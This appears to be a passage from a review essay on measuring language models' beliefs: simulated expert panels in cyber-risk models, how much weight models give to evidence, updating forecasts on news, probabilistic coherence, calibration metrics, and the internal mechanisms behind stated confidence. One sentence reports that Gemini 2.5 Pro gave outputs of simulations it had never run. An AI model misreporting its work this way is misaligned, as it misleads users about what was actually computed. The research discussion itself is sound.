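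Some of the agent descriptions listed for Cybench hint at the score, such as one that attributes Gemini 1.5 Pro's "lower success" to weaker hacking ability. If a panel saw such a description of the agent whose score was missing, the prompt contained part of the answer. An evaluator could check whether the descriptions affected the estimates by rerunning the test with only the agents' names. Swapping the names of a strong and a weak agent would also show how much the estimates depend on the names.

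Lorenz and Fritz also tried adding evidence, in a repeat of a 2019 study that had asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When they added observations from after 2018 to the prompt, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. For the year 2300 under high warming, the estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. Some of these observations appeared in a 2023 paper, before GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024, so they may already have been in its training data. Evidently, having a fact in the training data does not have the same effect as having it in the prompt. It is unclear whether a few years of observations should change a forecast for 2300 by a fifth, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the shift was the right size.

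Kauk's survey supplied no documents, so there was nothing comparable to remove in order to test the 10%.

### Simulated experts in cyber-risk models

The ransomware study was part of a larger project at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion report published the same month applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The human experts covered only ransomware against small firms, and the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas for the other eight scenarios.

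Before relying on simulated experts, the researchers varied the attacker's skill and the defender's precautions, and reported that the estimates responded coherently. The methodology paper also describes a test of a human reviewer, in which the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. A similar test would be useful for simulated experts, because an estimator that accepts any figure it is given is too sensitive to evidence.

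For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the four factors are multiplied, halving two of them cuts the total to a quarter. The human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times higher than the simulated experts did, and Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low.

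Nobody knows the true values, so the human experts may be the ones who are wrong. Language models also don't always give the lower figure, and the direction of any bias seems to depend on the model. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated 175 attackers for the most capable AI, while the human panel estimated 30 and GPT-5.1 estimated 27.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This could be genuine agreement, or the personas may have been too similar to produce different opinions. The small differences between personas in *Scalable Delphi* make the second explanation plausible. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

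The most revealing result is that, for some factors, the estimated help to attackers sometimes fell when the benchmark task got harder. Each prompt described a task and instructed the simulated expert to assume that attackers had an AI capable of that task and all easier ones. A harder task therefore meant an AI that could do everything the previous one could and more, so the estimates should never have fallen. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have reacted to how relevant the task was to the step in the attack, or that it may have judged difficulty more accurately than their ranking. The second explanation seems less convincing, because even with a faulty ranking, each AI in the sequence could do everything the one before it could. Human estimates rose more steadily, perhaps because the experts saw all the tasks at once.

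These estimates changed with the supplied evidence, but sometimes in the wrong direction. An evaluator who checked only whether they changed would have missed this problem.

In two scenarios, the models' estimates of expected harm were lower when attackers had current AI than at baseline. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. The baseline came from historical data and human review, whereas Claude produced the estimates for attackers with AI. The comparison therefore changed the estimator as well as the attackers' tools. Having Claude estimate the baseline too would have made the comparison closer to a proper ablation.

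Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts. They consider simulated experts promising, but say that the outputs reflect the models' training and that calibration against known outcomes remains unresolved. They also worry about the circularity of using language models to estimate the risks of language models. *Scalable Delphi* contains a small example of this circularity. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the agents on Cybench, so when its score was the missing one, the Claude panel was estimating its own model's performance. That estimate could be compared with the true score, but a model of future cyberattacks can't be checked this way.

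### Why sensitivity does not establish belief

If removing the audit reliably changes the hospital estimate, the estimate depends on the audit, at least for that model and prompt. This doesn't show that the language model believes the estimate. A spreadsheet that multiplies the four factors of a cyber-risk model would also respond correctly to a change in any of them, but we wouldn't say it has beliefs about ransomware. A language model might similarly have learned how the figures in analysts' reports change with the facts, and reproduce that pattern without holding a view of its own.

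Much of the evidence in these studies was also hypothetical. A simulated expert can predict heavy losses if attackers get a very capable AI, without believing that they will get one. At most, it has a conditional credence, a degree of belief in one thing assuming another is true.

A lack of sensitivity also doesn't show that the model has no belief. A person who already knows that the hospital has good backups won't change their estimate on reading the audit. Likewise, if a model learned about the backups in training, deleting the audit from the prompt leaves that knowledge in the weights. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using an invented hospital, whose audit the model cannot have seen.

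## How firmly an estimate is held

Suppose an observer knows nothing about a coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. After seeing k heads in n tosses, the observer should put the probability of heads on the next toss at

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty tosses gives 21/42, both equal to 0.5. But if the coin then lands heads eight times in a row, someone who had seen two tosses should move to 10/12, or 0.83, while someone who had seen forty should move only to 29/50, or 0.58.

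*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief's *content* as what it currently predicts, and its *weight* as the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The two beliefs about the coin have the same content, but one has a weight of 2 tosses and the other a weight of 40.

A stated estimate doesn't show how firmly a model holds it. Two models might both put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10%, yet the same alarming report could move one of them to 30% and the other to 11%. Asking for an interval as well isn't enough, because the interval is also just something the model states. To find out whether the interval reflects how firmly the model holds its estimate, an evaluator has to add evidence and see how far the estimate moves.

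### Weighing a belief in coin tosses

Li and colleagues measured weight in nine models that anyone can download, ranging from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training fixes). They set up beliefs about a coin by six routes, four of which use text:

- a record that lists every toss in order
- a summary that gives the number of heads and tails
- a report, from a source with a known track record, that heads has a certain probability
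- an instruction to assume a certain probability.

The other two routes alter a model's activations. *Steering* adds a set of numbers to the activations to push them toward those a record with many heads produces. *Transplanting* copies the activations from the end of a long record into a short one.

The researchers then measured each belief in two ways. The *continuation* is the probability the model gives to heads rather than tails as the next item in the sequence. The *estimate* is the model's answer to a question, usually how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and sometimes how probable heads is on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same probability every time.

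To measure the weight, they added m new tosses, usually 16, and fitted the equation

p_post = c + a × π + S × κ.

Here p_post is the model's prediction after the new tosses, π is the proportion of heads in the original evidence, κ is the proportion of heads in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The slope a measures how strongly the prediction still follows the old evidence, and S measures how strongly it follows the new. The weight is

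w = m × a / S.

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. If a model's estimates responded equally strongly to the old and new evidence, w would be 16, and the 64 old tosses would count for no more than the 16 new ones. Some models give probabilities that are all pulled toward 50%, but this shrinks a and S by the same factor and leaves w unchanged.

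### Which answer shows the belief

In the three smallest models, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, the continuation and the estimate of the number of heads often disagreed about the content. The continuation of Llama-3.1-8B followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but a reported probability with a slope of only 0.01. A slope of 1 means that a readout fully follows the evidence, and 0 means that the evidence has no effect on it. The model's estimate of the number of heads followed the reported probability almost exactly, but the record with a slope of only 0.02. Someone who read only one of these outputs would have concluded that the model had ignored evidence that clearly affected the other.

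Earlier models showed a similar split. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on dice, coins and choices between abstract options. It compared each model's answer to a question, such as how likely a die is to land on 2, with the probabilities the model assigned to the words that could complete "The die lands on face". Models that correctly stated a probability of 1/6 could still strongly favor 1 when completing the sentence.

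Mondal and colleagues call the completion probabilities the model's Revealed Belief. That name is too strong, because these probabilities may reflect how often people write about each face rather than how likely the die is to land on it, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example.

The gap is smaller for larger models. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B's estimate tracked the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.97, although the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time. It had evidently worked out the proportion without an accurate count.

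### The same 64 tosses

A record of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts are the same evidence about the coin, so a model should hold its estimate equally firmly after either one. Li and colleagues paired records and summaries that had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far after both.

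Even that result depended on the question. The table gives the weight of 64 tosses in five of the nine models, for both questions.

| Model | Record, heads in next 100 | Summary, heads in next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
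| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Depending on the model, the nine models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they saw a record, and 9 to 151 when they saw a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The largest models treated records and summaries alike when asked about the next toss. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B gave the summary about three times the weight of the record, while Qwen3.5-397B gave the summary less than half the weight of the record.

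The layout of the new evidence also mattered. When Li and colleagues put the 16 new tosses on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed them with a slope of 0.36. When they added the tosses to the original line, the slope was zero. An ideal observer's slope would be 0.20 in both cases.

Reasoning removed most of these differences. Three of the models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B, also answered after generating a chain of thought. In it, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, it based its answer on the wrong total.

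Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a summary and a record a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and its replies alone cannot show whether the correct weight came from that reasoning.

### Keeping an answer without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models recompute a prediction from the text in their context each time they answer, rather than storing a count of the evidence behind a belief. The belief's weight would then be whatever the network recovers from the text each time. Even if a summary includes a total, such as "64 observations", a model that answers immediately needs only the proportion of heads and can ignore the total. A different question can lead the network to use different parts of the text, which would explain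 why the weight changes with the question.

They tested this by preventing Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record when it made its prediction. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48, so a running tally could have survived in the activations. But the prediction kept only 34% of its content and 29% of its weight. Transplanting activations gave a similar result. In Qwen3.8-27B, a short record that received the activations from the end of a 64-toss record was still worth about 2 tosses, compared with 21 for the long record.

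Steering gave less consistent results. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, it produced the same prediction as a record would, but 16 new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Li and colleagues would expect this of a belief with no text to support it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief survived the new tosses at least as well as one based on a real record. This may be because most of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, but the researchers steered no other model of this kind, so they could not check this.

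The evidence for rereading therefore seems good for the smaller models but incomplete for the larger ones. Li and colleagues also made predictions for the larger models in advance, and those about what determines the weight held in five of six cases, while those about the form this would take held in only three of eight.

The proper weight for a forecast about AI is harder to determine. Coin tosses can be counted, but nobody can say how many observations an extinction estimate of 10% should be worth. The beliefs in these experiments also came from the prompt or from altered activations, while the estimates in Kauk's survey came mainly from training. One result suggests that models differ greatly in how firmly they hold beliefs from training. When the prompt contained no evidence about the coin, Llama-3.1-8B adjusted its estimate after new tosses as little as if it had already seen 887 tosses.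 Qwen3.8-27B adjusted its estimate as if it had seen about 7.

An evaluator can still use the method to make comparisons. Suppose a model estimates a risk at 10% after reading a set of incident reports, and also at 10% after reading a summary of them instead. If one further report moves the second estimate much more than the first, the evaluator knows there was a difference that the matching figures didn't show, even without knowing how far either estimate should have moved.

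### How forecasts respond to news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) tested how models change their forecasts after reading news. They matched 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. Each model gave a forecast as of the day the question opened, and another as of the day the article appeared, with the article in the prompt. The researchers compared the change with the change in the human forecasts over the same period.

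The researchers found that the models' updates were inconsistent and often too small. When the models stated their confidence, it changed in the same direction as the human forecast (up, down or roughly still) in only 22% to 35% of cases. The models did better when they were asked only which way the article should move the forecast, with the best model's score rising from about 34% to nearly 49%. Also giving the models all the earlier articles did not consistently improve their results.

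Yuan and colleagues suggest that what a model learned in training anchors its forecast too firmly for a short article to shift it. The model would then be treating its initial forecast as if it had a great deal of evidence behind it. But the study's design allows other explanations. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a shift of 3 or 4 percentage points, even if that was appropriate. The human forecasters had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while even the full set of matched articles covers only part of it. The researchers also rescaled the human forecasts, turning a forecast of 90% into about 70%, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of the human and model shifts. And the models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

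Models can also give up a prior view too easily. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that the models' beliefs changed most when the first data arrived, which suggests that the data replaced most of their initial beliefs. Models therefore don't consistently update too little or too much, so an evaluator can't apply one general correction.

### Testing updates against a model's own numbers

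Besides comparing a model's updates with human forecasts, researchers can use *Bayes' rule* to test whether the updates are consistent with the model's other answers. The rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model says that a machine is equally likely to have fault A or fault B. It also says that a certain noise occurs in 90% of machines with fault A and 30% of machines with fault B. On hearing the noise, it should put the probability of fault A at

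(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the model gives 0.60, its answers are inconsistent. The error may be in the 0.60 or in one of the other numbers. If the noise actually occurs in 60% of machines with fault B, 0.60 is correct, and applying Bayes' rule to the model's own numbers would have made its answer worse.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb, which often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian updating. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models would use in Bayes' rule are inaccurate. An estimate that departs from the rule is therefore not necessarily bad, and replacing it with one calculated by the rule might reduce accuracy.

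Reasoning helps models update here, as it did with coins. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify invented proteins from a series of measurements, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones, but with reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. When the problem had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and did well. These results show that a model can calculate an update, but not that it had a belief before it calculated.

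### When answers don't fit together

Probabilities must also be consistent with one another at any one time. Potash (2026) notes in *Latent Coherence* that Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found language models breaking simple laws of probability in ways that resemble human errors. The 2024 study tested events that the prompt stated directly, whereas Potash asked seven recent models about things they had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful.

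Suppose a model says that a source is 60% likely to be careful. It also says that a claim from the source is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful, and 40% if it is careless. The overall probability of the claim should then be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, and these tended to occur where the direct answers were less accurate.

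Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps also varied, but around values other than zero. Gemini's lasting inconsistency was equivalent to about 7 percentage points for probabilities near 50%, and asking again would not remove it.

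Filbry and colleagues compared the answers models gave in separate conversations with those they gave in a single one. They looked for three types of error: probabilities that did not sum to 1, a broader event rated less likely than a narrower one, and different probabilities for the same event described in two ways. Across separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained an error for almost every combination of model and error type. Within one conversation, errors fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

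### No belief, or a noisy one?

Incoherent answers could mean that a model has no belief about the matter, or that it has one and reports it with errors. People's probability judgments are often incoherent too, and we don't usually conclude that they believe nothing. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. If a model's answers scatter around a coherent value, as GLM's mostly did, a stable belief reported with errors would explain them well. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts many of a capable model's answers, which supports the same explanation.

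Filbry and colleagues favor the other explanation. The models could follow the rules when they saw their earlier answers, so they attribute errors across separate conversations to "the absence of a persistent common representation". If a model works out a new number each time someone asks, it may have no earlier belief to misreport. Li and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because random error would not make the same evidence weigh five times as much in one form as in another.

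Neither side can settle the matter with coherence tests alone. If beliefs belong to instances, answers from separate conversations may simply report different beliefs. Agreement within one conversation is also weak evidence for a belief, since the model can read its earlier answers and calculate later ones to match. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model that has to think of an object in a guessing game could drift to a different object while keeping all its answers consistent.

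If a model's answers remain incoherent, they can't all accurately report a single coherent set of probabilities. The model might still have a biased belief, several beliefs that different questions bring out, or no belief at all. To narrow these down, an evaluator could reword the question many times and then add the same new evidence to each version. If the model has a single noisy belief, its answers should cluster around one value and shift by similar amounts when the evidence is added. If the size of the shift depends on the wording, as it did for most of the models Li and colleagues tested, the evaluator has little reason to attribute to the model one belief with one weight.

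## What stated confidence measures

Models attach several kinds of number to their answers, and an evaluator must check each kind differently. Kauk's 10% is a probability for an event, so an evaluator checks it against whether the event happens. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds that it is 90% sure, the 90% is its *stated confidence*, meaning how likely it says its answer is to be right. An evaluator needs the right answer to check it. An interval is a claim about where a true value lies, and about nine in ten of a model's 90% intervals should contain the true value.

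Kauk also asked for 90% intervals, but around a probability, which makes them hard to check. If a model puts the risk of human extinction between 5% and 20%, no outcome can fall inside that range, because humanity will either go extinct or not. An evaluator could still test the interval by adding evidence, as with the coin tosses.

A model can state its confidence before it answers, as a prediction of whether it will succeed, or afterwards, as a judgment of the answer it gave. Researchers have studied both, and the two estimates can differ.

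### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (often ten of them) and computes

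ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here N is the total number of answers, and n_b is the number in bin b. For the answers in that bin, acc(b) is the share that are correct, and conf(b) is the average stated confidence.

The *Brier score* works on single answers. If c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)².

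The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and states a confidence of 0.9 every time. The squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If the model states 0.6 every time, the score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

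No other constant does better than 0.6. If the model is right with probability q and always states c, its expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The choice of c doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when c equals q. Scoring rules with this property are called *strictly proper*. Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between c and y, the same model's average penalty would be 0.48 if it stated 0.6, 0.42 if it stated 0.9 and 0.40 if it stated 1, so it would do best by claiming to be certain.

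Neither constant policy helps a user decide which answers to trust. That requires *discrimination*, which evaluators usually measure with the *AUROC*. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares three ways for a model that is right 60% of the time to state its confidence.

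| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for right answers, 0.8 for wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

The model in the last row is the worst calibrated, but its numbers perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The middle row shows a perfectly calibrated model whose numbers don't separate them at all. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out that two models can have similar calibration on average while conveying very different confidence in individual cases.

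### Why calibration is not honesty

An evaluator can calibrate a model's stated confidence without changing the model. One method, *Platt scaling*, passes each stated confidence through an S-shaped curve. The evaluator fits the curve's position and steepness on questions with known answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, applied this method to the confidence that Llama-3.2-3B stated on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.568 to 0.008. The model's computations and outputs stayed the same, so a low ECE does not show that a model is honest.

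The correction also doesn't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) rescaled confidence scores taken from Kimi K2.6's token probabilities as it diagnosed hospital patients. Rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124 but left the AUROC at 0.686.

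Poor calibration doesn't show dishonesty either, since a model that states 90% and is right 60% of the time may be sincerely overconfident.

The Brier score gives a forecaster who wants a low score a reason to state the probability they believe. But when developers train a model on the score, they compare its stated probabilities with outcomes, not with its beliefs. Training would push the sincerely overconfident model toward stating 0.6. Its belief might change too, or it might only learn which number to state.

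Some researchers therefore compare what a model says with the model's own uncertainty instead of with the truth. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a measure that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024. The confidence C in a claim is the share of the model's other sampled responses that do not contradict it. The decisiveness D is how certain the claim sounds to a reader. A response then scores

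1 − average of |D − C|

over the claims it contains. If a model says flatly that someone was born in 1961, and half of its other samples give a different year, D is 1, C is 0.5 and the score is 0.5.

To compare models, the researchers average these scores, giving equal weight to each level of C from 0 to 1. A model that never hedges scores C on every claim, so its average is about 0.5, the same as that of a model that hedges at random. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that models not instructed to express uncertainty scored close to 0.5 or below. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models.

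This measure is closer to honesty than calibration is, but it treats how consistently a model gives an answer as how strongly the model believes it. Keeling and Street's objection to that applies here too, since an answer's frequency reflects token probabilities. A high score shows that the confidence a model expresses matches the consistency of its sampled answers. The score does not measure accuracy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer every time and called it certain would score 1.

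### How a model arrives at the number

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that token probabilities can be well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained with human feedback can state numbers that are better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that these stated numbers were still systematically overconfident when researchers simply asked for them.

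In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked or has already evaluated its answer by then. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, giving it a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The model's processing at each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so at the line break it has processed the answer but not the request.

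Steering the activations at the line break toward high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. If the model computed its confidence only on request, this steering should have had no effect. Steering at the colon just before the rating also changed it, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break didn't change the rating.

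The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the activations contained information about confidence, not just the content of the answer.

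Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the network's attention to particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the rating in up to about 21% of trials. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. They conclude that the network evaluates its answer as it finishes it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. They found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering.

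These experiments support the claim that, at least for trivia, an internal state that exists before the request helps cause the stated number. The model is therefore not simply making up a plausible figure when asked. But the effect was 21% against a background of 10%, so other routes may also contribute, and Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant pathway rather than the only one.

The stored state also contains information beyond the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%. Stated confidence was still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

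### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the correct ones and selected the cases where this made the model much less confident. They then traced which parts of the network accounted for the difference in confidence.

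In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers selected 3,000 of the 527,743 connections between components. Removing those 3,000 from either model eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases. Many of the same components appeared in the results for all three question sets.

Steering the top ten components away from high confidence improved calibration across all questions, not only the ones used to find the components. On PopQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it fell less, from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama. Stronger steering eventually made calibration worse in most cases.

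Lowering every rating by a similar amount could explain much of this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each component's output with a value that was the same for every question, Llama-3.2-3B's ECE on PopQA fell to 0.018. They report calibration and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the models' ratings became any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what the components respond to. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect". The researchers tried the correct answer, "politician", as well as a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and an unrelated phrase, "board game". On average, plausible wrong answers and unrelated phrases lowered the model's preference for high ratings about as much as correct answers did. They conclude that the model's confidence is in its own answer rather than in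 the correct one.

That conclusion seems right for the components the researchers found, but their choice of cases limits how far it generalizes. They set aside the cases in which inserting the correct answer raised the model's confidence, where a response to truth would be most likely to show up. The same search on these cases found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The models may therefore have one mechanism that inflates confidence in their own answers and another that responds to correctness.

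### Accuracy and confidence in different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that models have the information they need to state accurate confidence but fail to use it. They trained two kinds of probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The first predicts how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, using activations recorded when the prompt asked only for an answer. The second predicts the model's stated confidence, using activations recorded when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and told the model not to solve the problem.

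In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (before post-training), the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. But the two directions they used in activation space were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

The model's stated confidence could still be related to its accuracy, because perpendicular directions can carry correlated information. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found average angles of 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, against 79.1 for random sets. So the network doesn't seem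 to reuse its accuracy directions for stated confidence.

Their interventions are more informative. Steering along the confidence direction could lower Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on math problems from 64.7% to 23.1% or raise it to 99.0%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question and steered the stated confidence toward it. This reduced the ECE on math problems from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B.

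The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that the stated numbers did not. This does not show that the model had access to that information as a belief about itself. The researchers fitted the probe using the model's record on questions with known answers, so some of the improvement came from outside the model, as with Platt scaling.

Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship between confidence and accuracy depended on the prompt. They took the difference in average activations between high and low confidence and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two differences had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging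 it. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem was enough to produce the effect.

The three mechanism studies are easier to reconcile than they appear from their titles. Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of answers already given, mostly in a reasonably well-calibrated 27-billion-parameter model (ECE 0.12). Miao and Ungar studied predictions of success in models about a quarter of that size. A larger model might evaluate its answer and retrieve the result, while late components like those in Zhao and colleagues' models raise the number it states. Nobody has tested all of this in one model, and none of the studies covers forecasts of events such as human extinction, which have no known answer to evaluate.

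### Training models to state confidence

If a network contains useful information about its accuracy, training might teach it to state that information. Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B and registered the method and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data. The model initially gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.554. A probe on its activations reached up to 0.837.

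For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The registered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, these results meant the project should stop.

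Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501. The trained model stated 5% confidence for about half of its answers and 95% for almost all the rest. It was right 22.3% of the time in the first group and 77.1% in the second, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was still badly calibrated. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points, which means the training changed the model's answers as well as its stated confidence in them. The result is promising but needs replication, because it comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli changed the method after the first result.

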